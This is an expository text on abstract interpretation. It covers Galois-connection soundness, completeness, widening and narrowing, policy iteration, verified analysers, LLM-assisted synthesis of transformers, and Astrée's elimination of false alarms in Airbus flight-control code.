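The 1977 paper asks the designer to check only a local condition, that one abstract step covers one concrete step. The rest follows from a general theorem. Let F be the function that the program's equations define, and let F♯ be its abstract counterpart. Both are monotone, and α(F(γ(a))) ⊑ F♯(a) for every description a. Then

α(lfp F) ⊑ lfp F♯.

To prove this, write m for lfp F♯.

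1. By the local condition, α(F(γ(m))) ⊑ F♯(m) = m.
2. By the Galois connection, F(γ(m)) ⊆ γ(m).
3. By the corollary of Tarski's theorem, lfp F ⊆ γ(m), so m covers every reachable state.
4. By the Galois connection again, α(lfp F) ⊑ m.

The proof also works if F♯(m) is only below m. An analyser can therefore stop at any such m without finding the least fixpoint, which matters for loops. In a domain that has γ but no α, such as polygons, the designer can check F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) instead, and steps 2 and 3 still hold.

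Soundness carries over from single steps to sequences of steps, but precision may not. Let x be 0 or 1, and let a program compute y = 2x and then z = (y − 1)². Since y is 0 or 2, z is always 1. The best transformer for the first step gives [0, 2], which also contains 1. Since y = 1 would make z = 0, the best transformer for the second step gives [0, 1].

Earlier authors had often simply postulated the equations of their analyses. The Cousots found that Sintzoff's rule of signs was wrong and that Kildall's analysis of constants was not distributive. An analysis that is not distributive can still be sound, but it loses precision. Suppose one branch sets x = 1 and y = 2, the other sets x = 2 and y = 1, and the program then computes z = x + y. Both paths give z = 3. If the analysis merges the branches before the addition, x and y both become ⊤, and so does z. The Cousots showed in 1979 that a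 powerset construction can always repair such a domain, so that merging early loses nothing. Cousot notes that the repaired domain may be infinite, in which case the analysis needs another way to guarantee that it stops.

When a branch is impossible, any output also satisfies local soundness, because no state passes the test and there is nothing to cover. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) traces a fault in the Linux kernel to this weakness in the condition. The kernel accepts small programs from users, in a format called eBPF, after a built-in verifier has checked them by abstract interpretation. The verifier describes each register by four intervals and by a pattern that marks every bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Earlier work had proved the verifier's operations sound, yet for over three years they kept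 producing impossible intervals such as [15, 10].

In one example, the interval for a register is [0, 15] and the bit pattern shows that its value is exactly 15. The program tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it treated the branch as possible and reduced the interval to [0, 10]. It then used the bit pattern to raise the lower bound to 15. The correct result is ⊥, but the verifier has no such element. It kept exploring the dead branch and eventually reset the bounds to the full range. This caused the verifier to reject safe programs, though it did not make accepted programs unsafe. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a restart, and a whole cluster of computers lost its connections.

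The repair uses a function that finds the next number matching a bit pattern. For the interval [5, 11] and a pattern that allows only 4 and 12, the next match after 5 is 12, which is outside the interval. The two descriptions therefore have no value in common, and the branch can never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues verified the function with the proof assistant Lean and with Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, and it is now part of the mainline kernel. Their full check adds 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average.

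### When the abstraction loses nothing

A transformer f♯ is *complete* for f if α(f(X)) = f♯(α(X)) for every set X. This means that describing the inputs and then computing on the descriptions gives the same answer as computing exactly and then describing the result. Signs have a complete transformer for multiplication, because the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, but they have none for addition, as the sum −1515 + 17 showed.

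Even the best transformer can be incomplete. If x is 1 or 101, only 1 passes the test x ≤ 100, so the exact answer is [1, 1]. But the interval for x before the test is [1, 101], from which the best transformer computes [1, 100].

Cousot notes that the theorem above becomes an equality if F♯ is complete for F. Completeness gives F♯(α(lfp F)) = α(F(lfp F)) = α(lfp F), so α(lfp F) is a fixpoint of F♯ and lfp F♯ lies below it. The analysis then proves every true invariant that the domain can express.

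In 2000, Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Ranzato and Francesca Scozzari showed that completeness depends on the domain, because if any transformer on it is complete for f, so is the best one. They also showed that, for continuous functions, one can make a domain complete by adding or by removing as few elements as possible. Signs and addition illustrate the first method. To find the sign of x + y for every y, one must know how x compares with every number k, so the domain must contain all sets of the form x ≥ k and x ≤ k. The intersections of these sets are the intervals, so the interval domain is the smallest extension of signs that is complete for addition. Removing elements instead would leave a domain that records nothing about the value of x.

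Such repairs can't eliminate false alarms in general. Paolo Baldan, Francesco Ranzato and Linpeng Zhang proved in 2021 that a form of Rice's theorem holds for a class of semantics based on abstract domains, including some that record how long a program takes. No algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of such a semantics, and every decidable over-approximation of such a property wrongly includes infinitely many programs.

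Some researchers therefore measure how much precision an analysis loses. *Partial completeness* allows a limited distance between the exact answer and the computed one. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, give a condition from which such limits follow. It requires a constant k such that, for all inputs X and Y,

distance(α(f(X)), α(f(Y))) ≤ k × distance(α(X), α(Y)).

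If only identical descriptions are at distance 0, the condition implies that the best transformer is complete. X and γ(α(X)) have the same description, so the distance between their descriptions is 0. By the condition, the distance between the descriptions of their outputs is also 0, so α(f(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))). Sometimes the condition is known only for a different input abstraction from the one the analysis uses. The loss is then at most k times the largest distance between an input and the analysis's approximation of it, measured through the other abstraction.

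Campion and colleagues also give rules for proving that a program satisfies the condition by reasoning about its parts. These rules need side conditions, because two steps that each satisfy the inequality may violate it when run in sequence. This can happen because the property of the first step's output may differ from the one that the second step's condition uses for its input.

### Gaining trust in the operations

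Deriving each transformer by calculation, as with the test x ≤ 100, can help avoid mistakes. The designer starts from α(f(γ(a))) and simplifies it step by step until only computable operations remain, replacing an expression with a larger one where the exact one would take too much computation. The derivation is also the soundness proof. Cousot derived a complete analyser for a small programming language this way for a summer school in 1998. However, the designer can still make algebra mistakes, and the finished code may differ from the formula.

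Verasco, which Jacques-Henri Jourdan and colleagues presented in 2015, avoids both risks because a proof assistant has checked the soundness proof of the analyser's own code. It handles most of C, except recursion and dynamic memory allocation, and proves the absence of run-time errors. It works with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, so its guarantees also hold for the compiled program.

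In *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2026) used CompCert's framework for Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that might read memory after releasing it. For example, if v owns a block of memory and r refers to that block, assigning a new block to v releases the old one, and a later read through r would be an error. Polonius, an experimental checker in the compiler, tracks the places each reference may point into. The researchers realised that Polonius becomes an ordinary forward abstract interpretation if it detects errors lazily, without first working out which references the program will still use.

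They implemented this version in the proof assistant Rocq and proved that programs it accepts never access an invalid reference. An AI agent wrote the formal proofs under human guidance, following about 100 pages of proofs on paper. The result covers a core subset of Rust without closures, traits or unsafe code, and assumes that other checks, such as type checking, have already passed. It applies to the new implementation, and the evidence that this implementation agrees with the official Polonius comes from testing.

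Peng and colleagues built a tool that generates the transformers automatically. It makes random changes to small programs, keeps the more promising ones, and then uses Z3 to prove them sound for every width from 1 to 64 bits. If Z3 times out, the tool discards the candidate. The intersection of several sound answers is still sound, so no single program has to be precise everywhere, and the tool prioritises new programs that are precise where the existing ones are not. It can also make an unsound program sound by adding a condition. For instance, "the remainder of x divided by y is x" is wrong in general but correct whenever the largest possible x is below the smallest possible y. Where the condition fails, the program returns ⊤.

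The tool produced transformers for 39 instructions. The table shows some results for the domain that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 sampled 8-bit inputs on which a transformer gave the best possible answer.

| Operation | Always ⊤ | Synthesised | LLVM's own | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise "and" | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition | 29.6 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
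| Unsigned remainder | 16.7 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 70.6 |
| Exact unsigned division | 2.8 | 15.3 | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| Unsigned saturating left shift | 3.6 | 96.6 | None | 96.6 |

LLVM's developers have refined their transformers for over 20 years, and their transformer for addition is much more precise than the synthesised one. Synthesis is most useful where LLVM has no transformer or a weak one. The synthesised transformers added precision to LLVM's for 7 of 47 operations in this domain and 19 of 47 in the interval domain.

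Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write abstract transformers for neural networks. They mainly used DeepPoly, a domain that gives each neuron two constant bounds and two linear ones. A second model repairs syntax errors, and a checker based on Z3 either proves a candidate sound or returns a counterexample. Each unsound candidate gets a score for how far the true outputs fall outside its bounds, and the best one goes back to the model that wrote it, along with its counterexamples.

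One test used HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. For inputs in [−4, 4], one candidate used the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the upper and the lower bound. At x = 3 the function is 1 but the line gives 0.875, so the upper bound is 0.125 too low. GPT-5 produced a sound transformer without any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more rounds of feedback. On networks whose activation functions already had hand-written transformers, the generated ones certified the same share of images, for example 95% for one digit classifier.

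The checker cannot handle smooth functions such as GELU, which many language models use, so Gu and colleagues checked the abstract transformers for those functions by hand. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises again, but they assumed it was monotonic and took its constant bounds from its values at the two ends of the input interval. For inputs in [−2, 1], this gives roughly [−0.05, 0.84], which leaves out the minimum. The GELU transformer is therefore unsound, and the robustness results they report for GELU networks, such as 94% of images for one digit classifier, are not proofs until someone corrects the bounds.

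## Making the analysis of loops stop

With a sound transformer for every step, an analyser can try to solve a program's equations by Kleene's method, which starts from ⊥ and applies the equations repeatedly until nothing changes. For the loop that counts x from 1 to 101, the interval at the loop test grows from [1, 1] to [1, 2], then [1, 3], and reaches [1, 101] in round 101. If the limit were a billion instead of 100, the analysis would need about a billion rounds. If the loop had no limit, the upper bound would keep rising and the analysis would never end.

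Cousot recalls that he and Radhia Cousot first tried dichotomy and recurrence equations, with moderate success. Then they thought of moving every bound that was still changing to infinity. A program has finitely many variables, and each bound can move to infinity only once, so the process has to stop. They called this *widening* because it makes intervals larger.

### Widening and narrowing

A widening operator ∇ combines the description from the previous round with the newly computed one. It must satisfy two conditions:

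1. It covers both arguments: x ⊑ x ∇ y and y ⊑ x ∇ y.
2. Every sequence built with it stabilises: if x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ …, then the sequence y₀ = x₀, yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ ∇ xᵢ₊₁ stops changing after finitely many steps.

The analyser replaces its current description X with X ∇ F♯(X) until F♯(X) ⊑ X. If ∇ is the least upper bound, the result always covers both arguments, and in a domain of finite height the iteration always stops. On intervals it may never stop, as the counting loop shows. The standard interval widening keeps each bound that has not moved outwards. It replaces a lower bound that has moved outwards with −∞, and an upper bound with +∞. For example, [1, 1] ∇ [1, 2] = [1, +∞].

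The result of widening is usually too large. The Cousots noticed that they could improve it by continuing to apply the equations after the analyser had found a solution. These descending rounds can also go on for ever, so the Cousots introduced a *narrowing* operator Δ. Whenever y ⊑ x, it must satisfy y ⊑ x Δ y ⊑ x, and every descending sequence built with Δ must stabilise. The standard interval narrowing replaces infinite bounds with the newly computed ones and leaves finite bounds unchanged. Reversing the direction of widening would not have been safe, because extrapolating downwards can go below the least fixpoint and leave out reachable states.

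The table shows the whole calculation for the 1977 loop. The analyser applies ∇ and Δ only at the loop test and uses the ordinary equations everywhere else.

| Point | Round 1 | Round 2 (widening) | Round 3 (narrowing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After x := 1 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Before each test | [1, 1] | [1, +∞] | [1, 101] |
| Test succeeded | [1, 1] | [1, 100] | [1, 100] |
| After x := x + 1 | [2, 2] | [2, 101] | [2, 101] |
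| After the loop | ⊥ | [101, +∞] | [101, 101] |

In round 2, the equation at the test gives [1, 1] ⊔ [2, 2] = [1, 2]. The upper bound has increased, so widening sets it to +∞. In round 3, the same equation gives [1, 1] ⊔ [2, 101] = [1, 101]. This lies inside [1, +∞], so the upward phase ends, and narrowing replaces +∞ with 101. A further round changes nothing. The analysis has found the best intervals in a few rounds, and it would need no more rounds if the loop's limit were a billion. The finite upper bound at the exit also avoids the false alarm in the earlier array example.

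### Why a stable description is enough

The analyser can stop as soon as it has a description m that another round does not enlarge, so that F♯(m) ⊑ m. Such an m covers every reachable state, by the corollary of Tarski's theorem. Widening produces a guess at an inductive invariant, and the last round checks it, so the result is sound however rough the guess was.

The descending rounds are safe for a similar reason. Applying the monotone function F♯ to both sides of F♯(m) ⊑ m gives F♯(F♯(m)) ⊑ F♯(m), so the smaller description F♯(m) passes the same test. An analyser can therefore stop after any descending round. Cousot and Cousot (1992), in *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation*, report that for linear inequalities, descending rounds after the first often bring no significant improvement.

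### A filter that narrowing cannot repair

In the counting loop, narrowing worked because the test x ≤ 100 put a finite bound back into the equations. Control software often contains loops with no such test. Suppose x starts at 0 and each turn performs x := 0.5x + u, where u is a new input between −1 and 1. If x is in [−b, b] before a turn, it is within ±(0.5b + 1) afterwards. Plain iteration gives b = 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. The best interval is [−2, 2], which is stable because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

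Standard widening compares [0, 0] with [−1, 1] and, because both bounds have moved, returns [−∞, +∞]. Further rounds return the same interval because half of infinity plus one is still infinity. The equation b = 0.5b + 1 holds for both b = 2 and b = +∞, but the analysis is stuck at +∞, which is useless as a bound.

The usual remedy is a widening with *thresholds*. The designer provides a finite list of numbers, and a bound that changes moves to the next number on the list instead of directly to infinity. With thresholds at ±10, the first widening gives [−10, 10]. This interval is stable, since 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6, which doesn't exceed 10. Later rounds shrink the bound to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, halving the distance to 2 each time, and after ten rounds it is about 2.008. These have to be plain rounds, stopped after a chosen number, because the standard narrowing would leave the finite bound 10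 unchanged.

The threshold doesn't have to be close to the true bound. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, consider loops that apply any of several assignments x := αᵢx + βᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ < 1, to a variable that starts at x₀. Let M be at least |x₀| and at least |βᵢ|/(1 − αᵢ) for every i. If |x| ≤ M before an iteration, then afterwards |x| is at most αᵢM + (1 − αᵢ)M = M, so the interval [−M, M] is stable. Any threshold above the smallest such M therefore gives a stable interval, and their analyser tries a geometric series of thresholds.

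The analyser can also calculate the thresholds during the analysis. *Abstract Fixpoint Computations with Numerical Acceleration Methods* (2010) uses standard techniques from numerical analysis to estimate the limit of a sequence of bounds. In the filter, the bound rises by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, which suggests a limit of 2. A wrong estimate makes the analysis slower or less precise but can't make it unsound, because the analyser still checks that the interval is stable.

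### Where and when to widen

To guarantee that the analysis stops, the analyser must widen at one or more points in every cycle among the equations. In the counting loop, widening at the loop test is enough. *Deterministic Parallel Fixpoint Computation* (2019) notes that finding the smallest set of points that covers every cycle is NP-complete in general, so no efficient algorithm is known. In 1993, François Bourdoncle proposed a practical alternative that groups the equations into nested components, which correspond roughly to the program's loops, and widens at the head of each.

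The grouping also determines the order of analysis. The analyser iterates on an inner loop until the results are stable before it continues with the outer one, and it evaluates the code after a loop only when it has finished analysing that loop. Other orders also give sound results, but precision and running time can differ. *Using Bounded Model Checking to Focus Fixpoint Iterations* (2011) notes that there are few general results about which strategy is best, though some strategies do better in experiments.

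Widening at too many points can make an analysis much less precise. Suppose a loop performs x := y + 1 and then y := 0.5x, with both variables starting at 0 and thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and so on. The value of y never exceeds 1. But if the analyser widens after each assignment, it may raise the bound on y to 10. Then x can be 11, which widening raises to 100. That allows y to be 50, which widening also raises to 100, and the bounds keep growing in this way to infinity. Widening y only at the loop head gives the bound 1 immediately. Blanchet and colleagues describe the same escalation for assignments of this form. Their analyser avoids it by skipping the widening in any round in which a variable has just become stable, with a safeguard against postponing widening forever.

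Delaying widening for a few rounds also helps. In an example from Cousot and Cousot, x starts at 1, and each turn of a loop either adds 1 to x or resets it to 0. After one turn, x is in [0, 2]. Both bounds have moved, so [1, 1] ∇ [0, 2] = [−∞, +∞], and narrowing can't improve this, even though the much coarser sign domain is enough to prove that x ≥ 0. If the analyser takes an ordinary union in the first round, it gets [0, 2], and the next turn gives [0, 3]. Now only the upper bound is moving, so widening gives [0, +∞]. A threshold at 0 would have the same effect.

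*Loop unrolling* treats the first iteration, or the first few, as separate code before the loop. This helps when the first iteration differs from the rest. For example, a variable y might be 0 before the loop, set to 5 in the first iteration, and used as a divisor in every later one. A single interval for y across all iterations has to contain both 0 and 5, so the analysis raises a false alarm about division by zero. After unrolling once, the interval for the remaining iterations is [5, 5]. More unrolling usually makes the analysis more precise but slower.

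Relational domains need their own widenings. For octagons and polyhedra, the basic widening keeps the constraints from the old description that the new one still satisfies and drops the others. Suppose y starts equal to x, with x ≥ 0, and a loop keeps adding 1 to y. The first description is 0 ≤ x = y, and the second is 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ x + 1. The constraint y ≤ x no longer holds, so widening drops it and leaves 0 ≤ x ≤ y, which is stable.

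The implementation must use the widened octagon unchanged in the next round. The octagon domain normally computes all the constraints that follow from the existing ones, but Miné warns that doing this after widening can prevent termination, because it may restore constraints that the widening had removed. He reports that an earlier paper on a similar domain did not account for this problem.

Rounding also complicates the test for stability. An analyser that computes with floating-point numbers rounds its bounds outwards to remain sound, so an interval that is stable in theory may be slightly larger when recomputed, fail the test and trigger more widening. To absorb these rounding errors, Blanchet and colleagues enlarge each new interval by a small relative margin during the iteration but leave the margin out when they test for stability.

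### Why better information can make the result worse

Widening is not monotone, even though the transformers are. The interval [0, 1] is more precise than [0, 2], but

[0, 1] ∇ [0, 2] = [0, +∞], while [0, 2] ∇ [0, 2] = [0, 2].

With widening, a more precise starting interval can lead to a less precise final result, although both results are sound. Suppose each turn of a loop either leaves x unchanged or sets it to a new input between 0 and 2. If the analysis starts with x in [0, 2], that interval is stable and the analysis ends there. If it starts with x in [0, 1], the upper bound increases in the first round and widening raises it to +∞. Narrowing can't lower it again, because the branch that leaves x unchanged carries the infinite bound around the loop.

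Monniaux and Seidl (2026), in *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited*, call this *brittleness*. Users expect an analyser to find the same invariants in closely related programs, but with widening it may not. *Abstractions of Sequences, Functions and Operators* (2025) calls the design of widenings "a highly heuristic task" and recommends doing it alongside implementation and experiments.

Some remedies keep the widening but try to recover more of the precision it loses. Halbwachs and Henry, in *When the decreasing sequence fails?*, start from a fixpoint that further rounds can't improve, keep only selected components of it, and run the analysis again from there. *Efficiently intertwining widening and narrowing* (2015) alternates the two operators during the iteration, so that an overshoot in one loop has less time to spread to others.

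### Infinite domains against finite ones

A finite domain needs no widening. In the late 1980s, Richard Kieburtz and Marek Napierala argued that an infinite domain gives no more information than a finite one if the analysis has to terminate on every program. Their argument has some merit. If widening and narrowing produce the result A for some program, plain iteration over the domain with only the three elements ⊥, A and ⊤ would give the same result.

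Cousot and Cousot replied that this domain depends on the program, and that no finite domain works for all programs. Their proof uses a family of loops that count from n₁ to n₂, for any integers n₁ ≤ n₂. Interval analysis with widening and narrowing finds the invariant [n₁, n₂] inside each loop. A single domain that gives equally good answers must contain all these intervals, including the infinite chain [1, 1] ⊑ [1, 2] ⊑ [1, 3] ⊑ …, so it can't be finite, and plain iteration in it may never stop.

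The Cousots argued that a finite domain built for each program from the constants in its text may lack the numbers the analysis needs. For example, John McCarthy's "91 function" returns x − 10 if x > 100 and F(F(x + 11)) otherwise. An interval analyser called Syntox found that the result is always at least 91, a number that does not appear in the program.

They also proved a converse. For any finite domain that forms a Galois connection with the infinite one, there is a widening that reaches the same result in the same number of steps. This widening maps both arguments into the finite domain, takes their least upper bound there, and maps the result back. A badly chosen widening can still do worse than a finite domain, as the loop that resets x to 0 showed, and the theorem gives no method for finding a good one for a given family of programs.

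### Methods that avoid widening

*Policy iteration* solves the equations for the bounds more directly. In the filter, the upper bound satisfies b = max(0, 0.5b + 1), where 0 comes from the initial value and 0.5b + 1 from the loop body. A *policy* chooses one argument of each maximum. Choosing 0 gives b = 0. At that value the other argument is 1, which is larger, so the method switches to it and solves b = 0.5b + 1. The finite solution is b = 2. Neither argument exceeds 2 at that value, so the method stops with the exact bound. In general, the values rise with every change of policy, so no policy can recur, and because there are finitely many policies, the method must stop.

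Policy iteration can take far fewer iterations than plain iteration. *Coupling policy iteration with semi-definite relaxation to compute accurate numerical invariants* (2011) analyses a simulated oscillator with position x. Policy iteration proves x² ≤ 3.5 after 5 iterations. Plain iteration needs 1,188 to prove the same bound, and an accelerated version stops after 15 with the weaker bound x² ≤ 6. The iteration count understates the work policy iteration does, because each step solves an optimisation problem. The Cousots gave up on solvers of this kind because the solvers' numerical errors left no formal guarantee.

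Numerical errors can also prevent termination. Monniaux and Seidl found small examples in which a linear-programming solver made the method cycle between policies. They proved that for integers and floating-point numbers, descending rounds can replace the solver and always stop. On 3,800 randomly generated systems of equations, the replacement was about 31 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial solver. It also handles operations such as integer division, which earlier versions for integers did not support, but then it may return a solution that isn't the least one. Its performance on equations from real programs is not yet known.

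Policy iteration also works only with domains where the unknowns are numerical bounds, such as intervals, octagons, or sets of linear constraints whose coefficients the designer has fixed in advance. Unlike an analysis with polyhedra, it can't discover new coefficients.

*Acceleration* computes the effect of many turns of a loop at once. If the body adds 1 to x, k turns add k. In the counting loop, x is 1 + k at the test, with k between 0 and 100, which gives [1, 101] without iterating the analysis. Acceleration requires a formula for the effect of k turns. This is easy to find when the body adds a constant, but there may be no usable formula when the body branches or combines variables in complicated ways.

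## Running an analyser on real code and removing false alarms

An analysis that always stops can still be of little use if most of its warnings are false. This became clear when engineers began running analysers on rocket and aircraft control software.

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after lift-off. Its navigation software had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, into a signed 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer, so the conversion failed and the navigation computer shut down, just after its backup had failed in the same way. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where this number always stayed small enough, and had left the conversion unprotected.

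Interval analysis can detect errors of this kind. After the accident, Alain Deutsch, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, applied abstract interpretation to the Ariane code and later co-founded the company that sold the analyser Polyspace. Polyspace marks an operation green if it proves the operation safe, red if it proves the operation will fail, and orange if it can prove neither. According to Cousot, Airbus complained of too many false alarms. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that if an analyser raises false alarms on 5% of the operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines, someone needs several years to show by hand that none of them is an error.

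### From 1,200 alarms to none

In response, Blanchet and colleagues built the analyser that became known as Astrée. They designed it for one family of programs, which control engineers generate automatically from block diagrams. Each program is an endless loop that reads sensors, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The largest had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global and static variables. The team started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume practically every alarm was false.

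Their earlier analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. Their refinements reduced this to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC. In 2005, *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, reported proofs for large control programs with no false alarms, after a few hours of computation. Airbus used Astrée to prove that the flight-control code of the A380 has no run-time errors. Miné's *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that the Airbus programs that reached zero false alarms had up to a million lines.

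### Tracing an alarm to its cause

Astrée first computes its invariants without showing warnings. It then goes through the program again and warns at each operation that could fail under those invariants. After a warning, it continues with only the values that don't cause the error. So if an overflow warning turns out to be real, the results for later code cover only the runs in which the overflow didn't happen.

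To investigate an alarm, an engineer works backwards through the assignments that affect the variable involved to find where the analyser lost information. Blanchet and colleagues tried a *slicer*, which extracts all the code that can influence a given point, but the extracts were far too large. They found it more useful to follow only the variables the analyser knew little about. One cause often leads to many alarms further on, so a single repair typically removed dozens and sometimes hundreds.

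Once the engineer has found where the analysis lost precision, the repair depends on whether the domain can express the missing fact. If it can, one of the analyser's operations lost it. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the program computes x − 0.2x. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives [−0.2, 1]. Astrée now simplifies the expression to 0.8x first, which gives [0, 0.8], and adds a margin for rounding errors. In other cases the widening was too coarse. Late in the project, the Astrée team had to space the thresholds more closely to remove some of the remaining alarms.

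An analyser can also lose information where two paths meet. Suppose a function chooses a row from a table and computes y = ax + b, with x between 0 and 10. One row has a = 0 and b = 10, and the other has a = 1 and b = 0. In both cases y is at most 10. If the analyser merges the two cases before the multiplication, it keeps only the ranges [0, 1] for a and [0, 10] for b, so it computes an upper bound of 20.

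*Trace partitioning* postpones the merge. The analyser runs the rest of the function once for each row, gets [10, 10] and [0, 10], and then takes their union, [0, 10]. Cousot classes this as a form of the reduced power in which the condition attached to each description is the path that led to it. Partitioning everywhere would take too long, because each test can double the number of cases. Blanchet and colleagues used it only in a few functions that users selected, and merged the cases when the function returned. Most of these functions read matching entries from two arrays, and they found partitioning simpler than adding a domain for the relations between the arrays.

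Generated code often stores the result of a test and uses it much later. For example, it may set B to "x = 0" and afterwards compute 1/x only if B is false. If x is an integer between 0 and 100, interval analysis still includes 0 in the range of x at the division, which causes a false alarm. A *decision tree* keeps a separate interval for each value of B, so it has [1, 100] when B is false. Such trees grow quickly as variables are added. When the analyser could choose the variables freely, some trees had 36 true-or-false variables, which allows about 69 billion combinations. Limiting each tree to three variables made the analysis fast and kept it precise.

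### A new domain for digital filters

Some alarms remain because no domain in the analyser can express the invariant. Blanchet and colleagues found such a case by looking at variables for which the analyser had no bounds at all. The code was a *second-order digital filter*, which smooths a signal using its two previous outputs, X and Y. Suppose each turn of the loop computes

X′ = 0.8X − 0.25Y + t,

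where the input t is between −1 and 1, and then moves X into Y and X′ into X. If X and Y are both within ±M, then X′ can be as large as 0.8M + 0.25M + 1 = 1.05M + 1. This is more than M whatever M is, so no finite interval is stable and choosing better thresholds can't help.

The solution is to bound a combination of the two variables:

Q = X² − 0.8XY + 0.25Y².

Substituting the new values shows that with t = 0, one turn of the loop multiplies Q by exactly 0.25, so √Q halves. An input of at most 1 in size then adds at most 1 to √Q. If √Q is at most 2 before a turn, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 afterwards, so the constraint Q ≤ 4 is an inductive invariant. It describes an ellipse that lies between X = −3.33 and X = 3.33. When the filter starts from zero, its output never exceeds about 2.4, so the bound is somewhat loose, but it rules out an overflow.

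The same argument works for any filter X′ = aX − bY + t with 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b. If |t| ≤ T, the constraint X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k is stable whenever k ≥ (T/(1 − √b))². The team made this into an *ellipsoid domain*, which takes a and b from the code and allows for rounding. A reduced product passes the ellipsoid domain's bounds on to the intervals. The team had worked out the invariant by hand on typical examples, but the analyser could then apply it to filters nobody had inspected.

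### Assumptions that the code doesn't contain

Some alarms report errors that the code alone allows but that can't occur given how the machine it controls operates. Many of the early alarms concerned counters of external events, which would eventually overflow if the program ran forever. But the program counts each kind of event at most once per clock cycle, and the aircraft can't operate indefinitely. With a 10-millisecond cycle and at most ten hours of operation, for example, a counter that starts at zero can't exceed 3.6 million, far below the limit of a 32-bit integer.

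The team added a hidden variable, *clock*, which rises by 1 in each cycle, and a domain that bounds x − clock and x + clock for each variable x. The user supplies the maximum operating time and the ranges of a few hardware registers that hold sensor readings.

An analyser's proof depends on the input ranges that engineers supply. Given Ariane 4's range for the horizontal speed, an analyser could have proved that the conversion that destroyed Ariane 501 would never overflow. An engineer who narrows an input range to remove an alarm should therefore have evidence for the new range from the physical system, because the analyser can't check it.

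### Keeping the octagons small

The new domains also had to be fast enough for a program with 10,000 variables. Blanchet and colleagues therefore used packing for the octagons, giving each block of code a pack of the variables that occur in its linear assignments and tests. This produced 2,600 octagons with an average of four variables each. Larger packs did not make the analysis of these programs more precise.

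Astrée also reports which octagons improved its result, and only 400 of the 2,600 did. Rerunning the analysis with just those 400 reduced the time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. Leaving out an octagon can lose precision but can't make the analysis unsound, so the list remains safe to use after someone edits the program. The team would run the full analysis overnight to update the list, then run the shorter analysis the next day.

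Cousot's history reports that later analyses covered over ten million lines in an hour, but the kind of program matters more than its size. Miné writes that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but can't analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Its developers had to adapt it to handle new families of programs. For instance, they replaced its model of memory to support C's union types and pointer arithmetic. *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs* reports that they could keep the numerical domains because the soundness proof treats each part separately.

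### What "no run-time errors" takes for granted

Astrée's proof covers overflows, divisions by zero, out-of-bounds array accesses and similar failures. It doesn't show that the program steers the aircraft correctly. Engineers need a separate analysis to show that each iteration of the loop finishes before the next clock tick.

The proof concerns the C source code, so it applies to the program running on the aircraft only if the compiler translates that code faithfully. For example, some processors can multiply and add floating-point numbers in one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, and Blanchet and colleagues note that the compiler must not use it where the result would differ. The hardware must also work as specified, and the analyser must have no bugs that affect the proof. Astrée, unlike Verasco, has not been checked with a proof assistant.

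The guarantee also depends on which language features a program uses. Astrée doesn't support recursion or dynamic memory allocation, which embedded software rarely needs. The 2003 version rejected unsupported constructs with an error message.

### Tools that miss bugs on purpose

Outside safety-critical software such as flight control, many developers prefer a tool that misses some bugs but raises few false alarms. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, argued in 2010 that developers who see too many false reports start to ignore the tool and then miss the true reports as well. Facebook's engineers found that developers fixed almost none of the bugs in a long list from an overnight run, but fixed most of those that a very similar analysis showed them while they were reviewing a change. If the goal is to have fewer bugs next month, a tool that finds half of them and leads developers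 to fix them is better than a sound tool whose reports they ignore.

In 2015, Benjamin Livshits and nine colleagues published a more principled defence, a manifesto called *In Defense of Soundiness*. They observed that practically every published analysis of whole programs in a realistic language is unsound somewhere. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a string as code. If the string is unknown, a sound analysis must assume that the call may change almost anything, and nearly everything after it becomes ⊤. Researchers therefore usually ignore such features, often without saying so. The manifesto calls an analysis *soundy* if it over-approximates most of the language but deliberately treats a few known features unsoundly, and it asks researchers to state which ones.

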